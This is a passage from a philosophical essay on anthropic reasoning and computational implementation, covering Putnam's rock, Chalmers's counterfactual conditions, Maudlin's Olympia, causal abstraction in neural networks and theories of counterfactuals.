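- An answer is *relatively* correct if it is true relative to a particular reasoner, given that reasoner's position or information, as "it is raining here" is for the speaker in Bergen.
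- An answer is *conventionally* correct if it follows a rule that people have adopted, such as driving on the left in Britain.

If steps 1 to 5 hold, they rule out an independently correct answer that mentions no reasoner. They don't affect the other two senses of correctness, and they still allow independently correct answers that do mention a reasoner. The passenger's velocity relative to the track is an independent fact, even if no reasoner is standing on the track. In the same way, "relative to a reasoner with this information, that brain runs this algorithm" could be independently true, and an all-knowing being could know it.

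jollybard may not have wanted more than that. In a follow-up, jollybard described the target as "the ontological realism of anthropic binding" and added that there ought to be some subjective measure of how similar two physical systems are. If a penguin shares some subsystems with you, and you care about the anthropic weight of those subsystems, then you should care about penguins. Nor did jollybard think the question idle. When another commenter couldn't see what depended on it, jollybard asked whether the bigger brain should receive a million dollars or whether the commenter didn't care.

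Showing that a relative answer *could* be correct doesn't tell us what that answer is. By rule, the word "here" refers to the place where the speaker is. Nobody has a comparable rule that takes a reasoner's situation and returns 1/2 or 2/3 as the probability of being the heavy brain. The two brains have the same information, so the same credence is correct for both relative to that information, but this doesn't determine which credence it is. A convention could supply a rule, but two communities with different conventions would then have nothing to disagree about.

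mako yass's reply, that binding is just a construct of agents on some accounts, concedes step 5 on those accounts but not step 6, since people can be right or wrong about constructs such as prices. It also doesn't concede that any of those accounts is true.

The reply included a passage that mako yass had cut from the post as too speculative. Suppose an agent's goals could only concern the state of the physical world and couldn't refer to "I". Then the probability of being the heavy brain wouldn't affect what either brain did. Both would serve whichever beings matter most under their theory of cosmological measure (how much each part of reality counts). mako yass admits that cosmological measure is full of open problems too, though perhaps fewer. So the proposal replaces one question about weight with another. It also changes the puzzle, because the brains in the original are selfish.

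### Who does the binding?

If an answer is correct only relative to a reasoner, there must be a reasoner, and this leads to a regress. Suppose Ana's brain runs an observer's algorithm only relative to a reasoner, Ben. If reasoners are observers, then by step 1 Ben must run an algorithm too, and by steps 2 and 3 he runs it only relative to a reasoner, say Carla. The chain either continues forever, returns to Ana, or stops at someone who is a reasoner regardless of how anyone else interprets them. If it stops, at least one physical system has a point of view independently of any reasoner, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

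The explanation becomes circular if the chain returns to Ana. People do interpret themselves, but Ana's interpreting is one of the activities that the fact that her brain runs the algorithm was meant to explain. Prices don't have this problem, because they depend on buyers and sellers, who would exist even if nothing had a price.

Searle raised the same difficulty for the view that the brain is a computer. An ordinary computer has a user who treats its voltages as zeros and ones, but if the brain is a computer, he asked, "who is the user?" The standard reply was that an intelligent task breaks down into simpler and simpler ones, until the simplest need no intelligence. Multiplying six by eight becomes repeated addition, and addition becomes operations on zeros and ones. Searle answered that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to treat the states at the bottom as zeros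 and ones.

The regress also has a first-person version. "I am the heavy brain" is true relative to the heavy brain and false relative to the triple one, and asking which of the two applies to you repeats the original question. The comparison with "here" offers a reply. A lost hiker's "here" refers to the spot where the hiker is standing, even if the hiker has no idea where that is. "I" refers in the same way to whoever thinks it, so no further fact has to select a speaker. But this reply assumes that each thought occurs in a definite physical system, which the first version of the regress puts in doubt. One participant in *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* starts instead from the first-person perspective, holding that "me", "here" and "now" are identifiable directly from it, without any objective feature to mark them out.

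jollybard could stop the regress by allowing that what a physical system would have done is an objective matter, or that something other than an algorithm makes a system a reasoner. The first gives up step 3 and the second gives up step 1. The regress therefore doesn't identify the false premise, but it is a good reason to think that one of the first three is false, at least if taken without qualification.

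### Burock's dilemma

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, reaches a related choice by criticizing the statistical use of facts like "I am an observer", as in the self-sampling assumption. He argues that either observers are metaphysically special or there is no reason to privilege one physical pattern over another.

He adapts the story of the amnesiac in the library to show that self-location needs nothing special. Engineers switch off two robots, place them on different floors and switch them on again. Robot A finds a map marked "You are here". It links "you" to its model of itself, stores the marked point as its location and walks out of the building. A programmer could explain every step as updating a variable.

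If being an observer requires only that, the reference class becomes enormous. Burock thinks it would include car navigation systems and most living organisms. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* raises the same worry about a program that prints one of its own variables, an arrow that points at itself, and two mirrors that face each other. Burock adds that we could model all such systems with ordinary statistics, and that ants would be more useful to cosmologists than observers are, because an ant is a well-defined physical structure.

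If observers are special instead, he thinks the probabilities stop making sense. To calculate the probability of "I observe a white room" given a physical theory, you have to express that sentence in the theory's terms. Physical theories have no terms for first-person experience, so on his view the probability is undefined, not just low.

jollybard's position is close to the second option, since it has nature privileging no pattern and leaves any privileging to reasoners. The regress pushes it towards the first, because a reasoner who needs no interpreter would be special in just the way that Burock has in mind.

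The options Burock offers may not be the only ones. We can have reasons to count only some systems without thinking them metaphysically special. For example, we can count the prisoners in Bostrom's dungeon but not the walls, because only the prisoners can guess the colour of their cells. Burock objects that "reasoning" is too vague to mark the boundary. But he also says that defining the reference class is no harder than defining a heap, and "heap" has clear cases despite being vague, since a million grains of sand are a heap wherever the boundary lies.

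Burock's other main example is less convincing. Suppose there are three green balls in one group and 5,000 in another, and you have one of them. The probability that it came from the larger group is 5000/5003, and he points out that you would reason identically about being one of 5,003 people. He concludes that observers play no role in the calculation. But one ball is singled out because *you* have it, and without a holder there would be no question about where "your" ball came from.

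The robots are a better case because nothing outside robot A has to single it out. Its camera feeds its own memory, so the location it stores is its own. Similar wiring would give each of the two brains a correct answer in the mirror. If this wiring is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on any reasoner, it could also end the regress. But it wouldn't determine how much weight the triple brain has, because each of that brain's processors has its own copy of the "self" variable and the wiring diagram doesn't show how many to count.

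## When a physical system counts as running an algorithm

Step 2 of jollybard's argument, that whether a system runs an algorithm depends partly on what it would do with other inputs, comes from an older debate. Philosophers added this counterfactual condition to the definition of computation because, without it, every rock would count as a computer.

Under the simplest definition of implementation, a system has run an algorithm if its physical states can be paired with the algorithm's states and occur in the order the algorithm requires. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in *Representation and Reality* (1988) how easy this condition is to satisfy.

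His construction uses an automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. A simple example alternates between two states, A and B. Over four seconds, a rock's atoms keep moving and its temperature drifts, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call its four successive states $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$, and define A as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", then the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. By the simple definition, it has run the automaton.

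Other patterns work too. If we define A as "$s_1$ or $s_2$", B as $s_3$ and C as $s_4$, the same rock runs an automaton that goes A, A, B, C over the same four seconds. Longer programs only need more moments. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system runs every automaton of this kind. If observers are algorithms, this is a serious problem for anthropic binding, because the systems that could be you would include the rock as well as the two brains.

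A second puzzle looks similar but has a different source. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, and each can be at high or low voltage:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

The gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. It therefore computes AND if high voltage means 1, and OR if high voltage means 0, because the output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. No measurement of the gate favors either reading. Unlike the rock, the gate responds reliably to every input, so a rule about counterfactuals could disqualify the rock. But the gate satisfies such a rule under both readings, so the rule can't determine whether it computes AND or OR.

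### Chalmers's reply and his concession

The philosopher David Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) by requiring the mapping to hold for states and inputs that didn't occur as well as for those that did. An automaton's rule is a conditional, "if in A, go to B", and it covers every way of being in A. If a kick had put the rock in a state that isn't on Putnam's list, Putnam's definitions wouldn't have classified that state as A or B, and nothing guarantees what would have come next.

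He then found that, for automata without inputs, this requirement achieves very little. The rock needs only a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that moves reliably through a long series of distinct states, and a dial is any part that can be put in one of many settings and stays there. Let odd clock readings count as A and even readings as B. However hard the rock is kicked, B follows A as long as the clock keeps going, so the conditional is true for every way the rock could have been in A.

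The dial provides physical counterparts for states that the actual run never reaches. Suppose the automaton also has a state C that leads to A, but no other state leads to C. A run that starts in A never visits C, so the clock readings alone give C no physical counterpart. You can fix this by letting dial setting 1 stand for runs that start in A and setting 2 for runs that start in C. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone through C, A, B, A. Chalmers conceded that any system with a clock and a dial runs every automaton without inputs, and it is hard to think of an everyday object without them.

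Adding inputs to the definition helps less than you might expect. A device might give the right output for every series of inputs, keep a record of those inputs, and have a dial. You can pair each possible record with the internal state an automaton would be in after those inputs, so the device counts as running every automaton with that outward behavior. The definition therefore can't distinguish a thinker from a huge table of prepared answers.

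Chalmers's solution was to require that states have parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values instead of a single letter. Each value must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the rule prescribes.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a small machine to show what this adds. It stores two bits, $x$ and $y$, receives an input bit $u$ at each step, and outputs $x$. At each step, $x$ takes the old value of $y$, while $y$ becomes 1 if exactly one of $u$ and the old $x$ was 1, and 0 otherwise. If the machine starts with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$ and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, it outputs 0, 1, 1, 1. A recording that plays back 0, 1, 1, 1 matches this run but can give the wrong output for other inputs. A table that lists the right output for every possible series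 of inputs is always right. But if you change $y$ from 1 to 0 in the real machine at the start, the next output is 0 instead of 1, and an ordinary table has no part that you could change to get the same effect.

So the relevant counterfactuals concern a system's internal states as well as its inputs, and their number grows quickly with the number of parts. A machine with ten binary parts has 1,024 states, and the rule gives each part a next value for each state. That makes 10,240 conditionals for every possible input, and the same ten physical parts have to satisfy all of them. Putnam could invent a new definition for each moment of the rock's existence, but here the definitions have to stay the same across all the conditionals. A rock is extremely unlikely to meet the conditions for anything as complicated as a mind.

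### Olympia

Chalmers's reply makes running an algorithm depend on events that never happen. If experience depends on running an algorithm, then experience depends on them too. Seven years before Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Tim Maudlin had already built a thought experiment to show how strange this is, in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Assume that some program, run on some particular input, produces an experience. Maudlin's opponents have to grant this, because they think that the right computation is enough for experience.
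2. Run the program once on an ordinary machine and record every step. Let the machine's memory be a row of water troughs, with a full trough standing for 1 and an empty one for 0.
3. Build a second machine, Olympia, that can only replay the record. Her troughs stand in the order in which the recorded run used them, and pipes connect any that represent the same memory location. An arm travels along the row once, filling or emptying each trough as the record dictates.
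4. Olympia goes through the same series of memory changes as the original. But the arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so she isn't running the program.
5. Now attach a copy of the original machine at each step, stopped in exactly the state that the original had reached by then. If a trough ever has the wrong water level, a trigger starts the copy at that point, and the copy finishes the computation correctly.
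6. With the copies attached, Olympia would respond correctly to any other input. She now satisfies the counterfactuals, so she runs the program.
7. Give her the recorded input. Every trough has the expected level, no trigger goes off, and the copies never move.

Olympia does exactly the same things with or without the copies. Maudlin also assumes that experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. If so, Olympia has the experience either in both cases or in neither. But it runs the program only with the copies, so running the program can't be what determines whether it has the experience.

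This is awkward for anyone who thinks experience depends on counterfactuals, because they have to say that Olympia has her experience only because of copies that never do anything. If one of the triggers had rusted solid, she would no longer respond correctly to every input, so her experience might be absent or altered even though the trigger was never going to be needed. Bostrom's sheet of insulation raises the same problem.

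You can resist Maudlin's argument by rejecting his additional premise. A wine glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, so what an object would do can be a physical fact about it now. Attaching the copies changes Olympia's dispositions, just as packing a glass in foam changes how easily it breaks. But a toothache, unlike fragility, is something that happens at a particular time, and it's strange for what is happening then to depend on a rusty trigger that nothing touches.

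Alternatively, you could drop the counterfactuals and say that replaying the record is enough. But then you have no obvious way to exclude Putnam's rock, so you seem to need a counterfactual requirement, even though Olympia seems to rule one out.

Kanai and Ma try to solve both problems with one condition. They accept that counterfactuals matter, but only those carried by parts that are helping to produce the system's current state. In their tiny machine, the part that stores $y$ meets this condition because the machine reads and rewrites it at every step, and you would change that same part to find out what would happen if $y$ were different. The copies attached to Olympia fail because they are idle, so the verdict on her is the same with or without them, as Maudlin thinks it should be. The rock fails too, because its supposed states don't respond to interventions in the way the program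 requires.

This improves on saying that all dispositions count, but idle machinery is still hard to exclude. Suppose we take the original machine, rather than Olympia, and delete one of the rules it never needs for the recorded input. The machine still reads and rewrites the same memory, and nothing about this run changes, but it would now make a mistake on some other input. If we delete the rest of the unused rules one by one, the machine ends up able to do only this run. Either those rules mattered to the experience, in which case idle machinery matters after all, or the experience doesn't depend on most of the counterfactuals that distinguished the original from a recording. Brains raise the same issue, since many neurons are silent at any given moment but would fire if the stimulus were different.

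It's also unclear how to test whether a part contributes. Kanai and Ma remark that you can remove the idle component from Olympia without changing the present dynamics. But if you remove any one of the three voting processors from the triple brain in mako yass's puzzle during a run without faults, the other two still agree, and the body does what it would have done anyway. By that test each processor is idle, although the three together aren't. The condition therefore has to be about whether a part is active, which requires an account of which processes in a part count as activity.

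### Does computation need a mapmaker?

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner 2026), published by Google DeepMind, takes the more radical view that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" and not part of physics. Voltages vary continuously, but an algorithm has a finite set of symbols, so someone has to decide which voltages count as which symbol. Lerchner calls this alphabetizing and thinks that only an active agent who has experiences can do it. He concludes that computation presupposes experience and therefore can't produce it.

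Lerchner's conclusion is about whether computers could be conscious, though it also bears on binding. Like jollybard, he makes the algorithm depend on a reasoner, but he avoids the regress in which every reasoner needs another to interpret it, because his mapmakers' experience doesn't come from an algorithm. On his view, if an artificial system were conscious, it would be because of its specific physical constitution. He therefore rejects step 1. Like Searle, he could accept much of the rest without concluding that points of view depend on anyone's interpretation.

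Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that Lerchner has combined several kinds of choice, some more arbitrary than others. In his example, you could read a single changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as a series of stock prices. Ma and Kanai grant that nothing in the voltage favors one reading. But these readings are only labels, and describing a system as a computer also requires choosing its variables and a level of detail.

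Labels are names such as "0" and "1". You can swap them without changing any prediction about the system, so no choice of labels can be wrong. The AND/OR gate is an example.

A partition is a choice of where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which interventions to consider. For example, you could describe a brain by its neurons' firing rates or by their membrane voltages. Ma and Kanai admit that scientists have to make this choice, but argue that it can be wrong in a way that labels can't. If you pick variables that are supposed to control one another, and changing one doesn't affect the others as you predicted, you chose the wrong partition.

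The grain is the level of detail, and they think the system's own dynamics can fix it once the partition is in place. One measure they mention is effective information. You put a system into each of its states equally often and ask how many bits its next state carries about where you put it. Take a system with eight states. From any of the first seven it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it never leaves. At the level of single states, the effective information is

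$$3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

If you group the first seven states together, you get two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the effective information is exactly 1 bit. The coarser description is more informative about what the system will do, and two people applying the measure would agree on this whatever they called the states.

Lerchner can reply that choosing which interventions to consider is itself choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that a choice of interventions can yield a false prediction, whereas an alphabet can't. Egan argues similarly in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that describing a visual system by the mathematical function it computes identifies a real property, the causal organization that enables the organism to detect edges.

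I think Ma and Kanai are right that Lerchner's argument about labels doesn't extend to everything else. Someone had to decide that 0.3 volts counts as low, but the next transistor switches regardless of that decision. Their alternative to his conclusion is limited, though. They say that the grain is independent of observers only given a partition, and that they have no principle by which the system itself selects one. They also concede that somebody has to choose the measure. Integrated information theory uses a different measure, which can select a different grain. On their view, labels are arbitrary, while partitions are chosen by people but can fail, so much depends on how often partitions fail.

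### When interventions aren't enough

Researchers can test this directly in artificial neural networks. They can read and change every number inside a network, so they can check counterfactuals about its parts that nobody could check in a brain.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation for this purpose. They describe both the physical system $L$ and the algorithm $H$ as causal models, meaning lists of variables with a rule that sets each one from the others. An intervention overrides some of the rules, for instance by holding a variable at a fixed value. The system implements the algorithm if there is a translation $\tau$ from the system's states to the algorithm's, and a matching $\omega$ between interventions on the two, such that

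$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, if you intervene on the system, let it run and translate the result, you get what the algorithm would have given under the matching intervention. This builds in the counterfactuals that Chalmers wanted, and it applies to parts of the system as well as to its inputs.

Whether a system counts as running an algorithm now depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. A circuit could instead have only two internal variables, one recording whether the first pair matches and the other recording the final answer. It has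 no variable for the second pair, but the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two variables agree, so a translation can supply the missing variable without losing any information.

The circuit passes the test for running the obvious algorithm if you allow this translation, but the corresponding interventions are awkward. To make the algorithm treat the first pair as matching, whatever the pictures, you change one thing. In the circuit, you have to fix one variable and rewire the other so that it depends only on the second pair.

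Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if you allow every translation, the test becomes almost worthless. Under five conditions, any neural network implements any algorithm for the same task, even though the definition includes interventions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
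- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough, and arranged so that the algorithm's steps fit into it in order.
- The network gives correct answers to the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this works. If a layer never loses information, its state identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can then find the value the algorithm would have had for that input and put it wherever you want. When you intervene on that value, the translation only has to map the new value to a network state that leads to the output the algorithm calls for, and the third condition guarantees that such a state exists. The translation is like Putnam's list of definitions, except that it covers every input and intervention rather than every moment of a rock's life.

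The theorem is weaker than the claim that a rock runs every algorithm, because the algorithm must give the same answers as the network. It can't show, for example, that a network for addition is playing chess. The result is closer to what Chalmers conceded for automata with inputs, where any device with the right behavior and a good enough memory counts as implementing the automaton. His requirement that states have parts was supposed to prevent this, but it doesn't if a translation can assemble the parts from anything.

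Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such translations in practice. They transplanted part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, and measured how often the output changed as the algorithm predicted. For a small network trained on a version of the two-pairs task, translations that only rotate or reflect the network's internal coordinates did noticeably worse in the third layer. More flexible translations did almost perfectly in every layer for two of the three algorithms they tried. With the remaining algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed around 50% on a yes-or-no question, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the translation's limited capacity. Geiger and colleagues' description of the required interventions as strikingly hard to find fits this one algorithm much better than it fits the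 rest of the experiments.

The results for language models are even more damaging. The task is to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks one accordingly. Flexible translations mapped this algorithm perfectly onto untrained models whose internal numbers were still random. In cases like that, it's hard to avoid the conclusion that the translation is running the algorithm and the model is only providing a distinct internal state for each input.

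As training went on, though, simpler translations became sufficient. For a model with 410 million parameters, a linear translation, the simplest kind tested on this task, came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, whereas the random version needed a translation with several layers. So a network that has learned the algorithm does seem to need a less complex translation than one that hasn't, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation can be before it no longer counts.

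Chalmers's original idea requires each part of the algorithm to correspond to a separate chunk of the machine, with no translation. This would exclude the random networks, but also some networks that have apparently learned the algorithm, because trained networks tend to spread information over many overlapping neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that, in earlier work on the two-pairs task, researchers couldn't match the algorithm to groups of individual neurons but found it after rotating the coordinates.

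Geiger and colleagues respond by accepting the permissive definition and placing the restrictions elsewhere. They are inclined to say that a strange translation does show implementation, but often explains very little. If a child really compares the results of two comparisons, you can predict that she will also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A translation tailored to the original pictures gives you no reason to expect this. Which translations are acceptable then depends on the kind of system and on what we want to explain.

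That seems sensible for psychology, but it can't be enough if observers are algorithms, because whether a child has a headache surely doesn't depend on what her doctor is trying to explain. Anyone who accepts step 1 needs a restriction on translations that comes from the system itself, and neither Geiger and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues claim to have one.

### What remains relative

The philosopher Oron Shagrir described a gate in 2001 that makes the remaining freedom easy to see. Its voltages can be low, medium or high. If both inputs are low, the output is low. If both are high, the output is high. In every other case it is medium. To treat this as a gate for zeros and ones, you have to group the three levels into two, and because the output of one gate may be the input of the next, the same grouping has to apply to both:

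| Level or levels that count as 0 | Level or levels that count as 1 | The gate computes |
|---|---|---|
| low and medium | high | AND |
| low | medium and high | OR |
| low and high | medium | nothing definite |

The grouping in the last row fails because the inputs 0 and 0 don't always give the same output. Two low inputs give a low output (0), while a low input and a high input give a medium one (1). This is what Ma and Kanai mean when they say that a choice of variables can be wrong. The other two groupings work for every possible input, and no intervention will show that either is mistaken. One groups medium with low and the other groups it with high, so more than the labels is relative.

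Step 2 is therefore true if running an algorithm is meant to be something that rocks and recordings don't do. Without counterfactuals, Putnam's construction succeeds. But step 2 is incomplete, because the counterfactuals have to cover the inside of a system as well as its inputs, and they give a definite answer only once you have chosen the variables. Olympia is consistent with all of this, since it could be that only a machine with the copies attached runs the program. But it casts doubt on the combination of steps 1 and 2, because together they make having a point of view depend on machinery that does nothing.

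jollybard's argument requires a relativity that comes from a reasoner's ignorance, and the need to choose variables doesn't supply it. Shagrir's gate computes AND under one grouping and OR under another even if nobody is ignorant of anything. Someone who knew every voltage in the universe would find the same two groupings acceptable and the same one unacceptable. Both "it computes AND when medium counts as 0" and "it computes OR when medium counts as 1" seem to be plain facts about the gate, at least if there are facts about what it would do with other inputs.

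The freedom to choose variables causes much more trouble for anthropic weight than the freedom to choose labels, because regrouping variables can change how many machines there are, while renaming 0 and 1 never does. Some regroupings are mistakes. For example, you can't treat the two halves of Bostrom's computer as separate machines before he adds insulation, because they don't respond independently to interventions. The triple brain is more like Shagrir's gate. You can describe it as three computers that vote or as one computer with spare parts, and both descriptions correctly predict what happens when a processor fails.

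## Whether counterfactuals exist for a being that knows everything

Someone presses 7 × 8 on a calculator, and it shows 56. If they had pressed 7 × 9, it would have shown 63. The calculator counts as multiplying only if claims like this are true, and according to step 3 of jollybard's argument, they hold only for a reasoner with incomplete knowledge. Suppose a being knows every law of nature and the state of the whole world at every moment. It knows which keys were pressed, but does it also know what the calculator would have shown for 7 × 9?

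A being that knows everything would have no use for one kind of "if". Suppose you can see the 56 and you know that the first number was 7, but you missed the second. You might say, "If they pressed 9, this calculator is broken." That sentence is about what to conclude if you learn that they pressed 9, and a being that knows everything never learns anything new. But people also say "if they had pressed 9, it would have shown 63" when they know that the key was 8, and knowing this doesn't make the sentence false or pointless. jollybard's remark that you seem to have had a choice of keys only because your brain is uncertain fits "if they pressed 9" much better than "if they had pressed 9", and the argument works only if the remark fits both.

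### Causes and the whole universe

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives jollybard some support in the epilogue to *Causality* (2009). He is answering a puzzle from Bertrand Russell, who noticed that the equations of physics are symmetric while causes run in one direction. Pearl considers a circuit with two components. One doubles a number $X$ to give $Y$, and the other adds 1 to $Y$ to give $Z$:

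$$Y = 2X, \qquad Z = Y + 1.$$

To find out what happens if somebody intervenes to set $Y$ to 0, you replace the equation for $Y$ with $Y = 0$. Then $Z$ is 1, and $X$ stays as it was. But you could also have written the original equations as $X = Y/2$ and $Y = Z - 1$, which have the same solutions. Replacing the equation for $Y$ would then make $X$ equal to 0 and leave $Z$ free. You can't tell from the equations alone which one to replace, but you can from a circuit diagram, because it shows which component sets which number. Pearl calls the replacement surgery, and he counts $Y$ as a cause of $Z$ if the value of $Z$ after surgery depends on the value you chose for $Y$.

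An intervention has to come from outside the system being modeled. Pearl writes that if you include the entire universe in the model, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Scientists avoid this by studying one piece of the universe and treating the rest as background. He illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand, an eye and an object. If we study the object, the moving hand causes a ray of light to change its angle, but if we study the brain, the ray of light causes the hand to move. He concludes that how we divide up the universe determines the direction of cause and effect.

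The drawing is weaker evidence than he suggests. The hand changes the light, the light reaches the eye, and the brain then moves the hand again, so both causal claims can be true of different moments, as with a heater and its thermostat. More importantly for jollybard, carving doesn't require ignorance, since a scientist can draw a boundary around the calculator and still know where the finger went. The all-knowing being could draw the same boundary, with the keypad inside and the finger outside, and surgery would then give 63. Pearl's remark therefore supports jollybard about the universe, which has no such boundary of its own, but not about the being.

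The agency theory of causation provides a better argument. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Price restates and revises the theory in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014). On a familiar view of colour, a tomato is red because it would look red to a normal person in normal light, so the concept of red depends on human eyesight. Menzies and Price thought that the concept of a cause depends on human action in the same way. On this view, we can still say that sunsets had colour before anything had eyes, because we apply our own concept to the distant past. We can also say that continental plates cause earthquakes, though nobody can move a plate, because the way they do so resembles things that people can control.

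Price also says that to make a decision, an agent must divide the facts into open ones, which her decision can settle directly or through its effects, and ones she treats as fixed. Anything she knows, or could find out before choosing, is fixed, because it makes no sense to treat the same thing both as information for the decision and as something still to decide. When she acts, she moves a fact from the open group to the fixed one.

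If the all-knowing being uses this scheme, nothing is open, because it already knows everything it will do. It is like the philosopher Michael Dummett's intelligent trees, which can think but can't act. On Price's view, such creatures can't use the concept of a cause. So complete knowledge may remove the standpoint from which people sort events into causes and effects, which is close to what jollybard wanted.

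But a being can know facts that it would have no reason to put in those terms itself. Price compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on each side of a border correctly use the word for those on the other side, while someone who belonged to no nation couldn't use it that way at all. Yet foreigners are real, and Price stresses that there are many facts about them to discover. A stateless anthropologist could find out exactly whom the Danes count as foreigners, and in the same way the being could know which events are causes for agents like us. Price also disavows any ambition to say what causation *is*. He wants to explain why creatures like us think in causal terms, so his version of the theory can't establish jollybard's conclusion about what exists. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) doubts even that explanation, arguing that agency can't fully account for the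 conditions under which people talk about causes.

### Answering from the laws

If a falling book presses a key, the philosopher Jim Woodward counts that as an intervention, just as if a finger had pressed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents his account, from *Making Things Happen* (2003), as an alternative to Pearl's. For Woodward, the fall qualifies because of its causal role, since it sets the key and doesn't affect the display by some other route, such as cracking it. The link between key and display would hold even if people had never existed. If our interests or abilities created such links, he argues, we would have god-like powers.

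Woodward does allow a small subjective element. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody calls a stranger in a distant city a cause of the death, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had turned up with the medicine. The visit isn't a serious possibility. Price takes this as support for his own view, since agents in different situations treat different things as fixed. But people's interests affect only whether they *call* the stranger's absence a cause, not whether the patient would have lived if the stranger had come. Step 3 is about conditionals of that sort.

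No book fell on the 9, so the being still needs a way to work out what would have followed. David Lewis proposed comparing possible worlds by how similar they are to ours. On his account, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world where A and C both happen is more like ours than any world where A happens without C. In some worlds where somebody presses 9, everything matches our world until just before the press, when a few neurons fire differently. Our laws hold from then on, and the display shows 63. In others, a second irregularity occurs inside the chip after the press, and the display shows 56. Those worlds are less like ours because they depart from our laws twice. A being with complete knowledge of our world could make this comparison better than anyone. Lewis also believed that the other worlds exist as fully as ours, which few philosophers accept, but you can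 make the same comparison between mere descriptions of worlds.

Tim Maudlin, who also invented Olympia, has a recipe that doesn't need a ranking of worlds. One of his examples in *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations* is the claim that the Hiroshima bomb wouldn't have exploded if it had contained titanium instead of uranium. To check it:

1. Take the complete state of the world at about the time the bomb left the plane.
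2. Replace the uranium with titanium and leave everything else alone.
3. Apply the laws of nature to the altered state and see what happens.

For the calculator, you take the state of the world at the moment the chip reads the keypad, close the contact under the 9 instead of the one under the 8, and apply the laws of physics. The being can do this without being ignorant of anything, because working out what follows from an altered state takes the same ability as working out what follows from the actual one.

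A being that knows everything does need the laws to evaluate counterfactuals. If it had only a complete record of history, it would know that this calculator showed 56, and what every other calculator ever showed, but it might have no way to tell what this one would have done instead. Lewis thought that laws are just the best summary of everything that happens, which raises the question of why they should tell us anything about what doesn't happen. Maudlin avoids this objection by treating laws as basic. The objection is about the nature of laws, so if it succeeds, it leaves an ordinary, half-informed person with no true counterfactuals either.

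Deterministic laws add a further complication. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* sets out two things most of us would like to say: if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the universe would have had the same initial conditions. But the same initial conditions and the same laws lead to the same choice, so it's hard to see how both claims can be true. Lewis accepted a small violation of the laws. The essay discusses a theory by the philosopher Gallow that is meant to keep both claims, and finds it unconvincing.

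The answer is 63 whichever side is right, because the chip receives the same signal whether a tiny miracle or a slightly different early universe made the finger move. The dispute matters for stranger claims, such as "had they pressed 9, the Big Bang would have been different", but you need only ordinary counterfactuals to find out whether something is a calculator.

### What the being still has to choose

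"Had they pressed 9" leaves open whether the being should change only the contact under the key, or also the finger's movement and perhaps the person's intention. Suppose the person was copying the sum from a card that read 7 × 8. If the being holds the card fixed, pressing 9 would have been a mistake. If it lets the card vary with the key, because this person always copies carefully, then the card would have read 7 × 9 and there would have been no mistake.

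You should hold the card fixed when asking what you can achieve by pressing a key, because pressing keys doesn't change what is written on cards, but let it vary when asking what you can learn about the card from somebody's keypress. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes argues for keeping these uses separate, and thinks accounts like Lewis's have problems because they use one relation for both control and evidence.

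The being may also have to choose a direction of time. Price imagines agents in a distant region of the universe where heat and disorder develop in the opposite direction, so they experience time the other way round. They would hold fixed much of what we call the future and disagree with us about which of two events is the cause. He thinks there is no objective sense in which we are right and they are wrong.

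None of these choices seems to require ignorance. After a chess game, a commentator who knows every move can point out that a different twentieth move would have been checkmate. She changes that move and keeps the earlier ones because she wants to show where the winner could have saved time. A purpose is enough to guide these choices, and a being that knew everything could have purposes too. It might want to tell a customer whether the calculator is worth buying.

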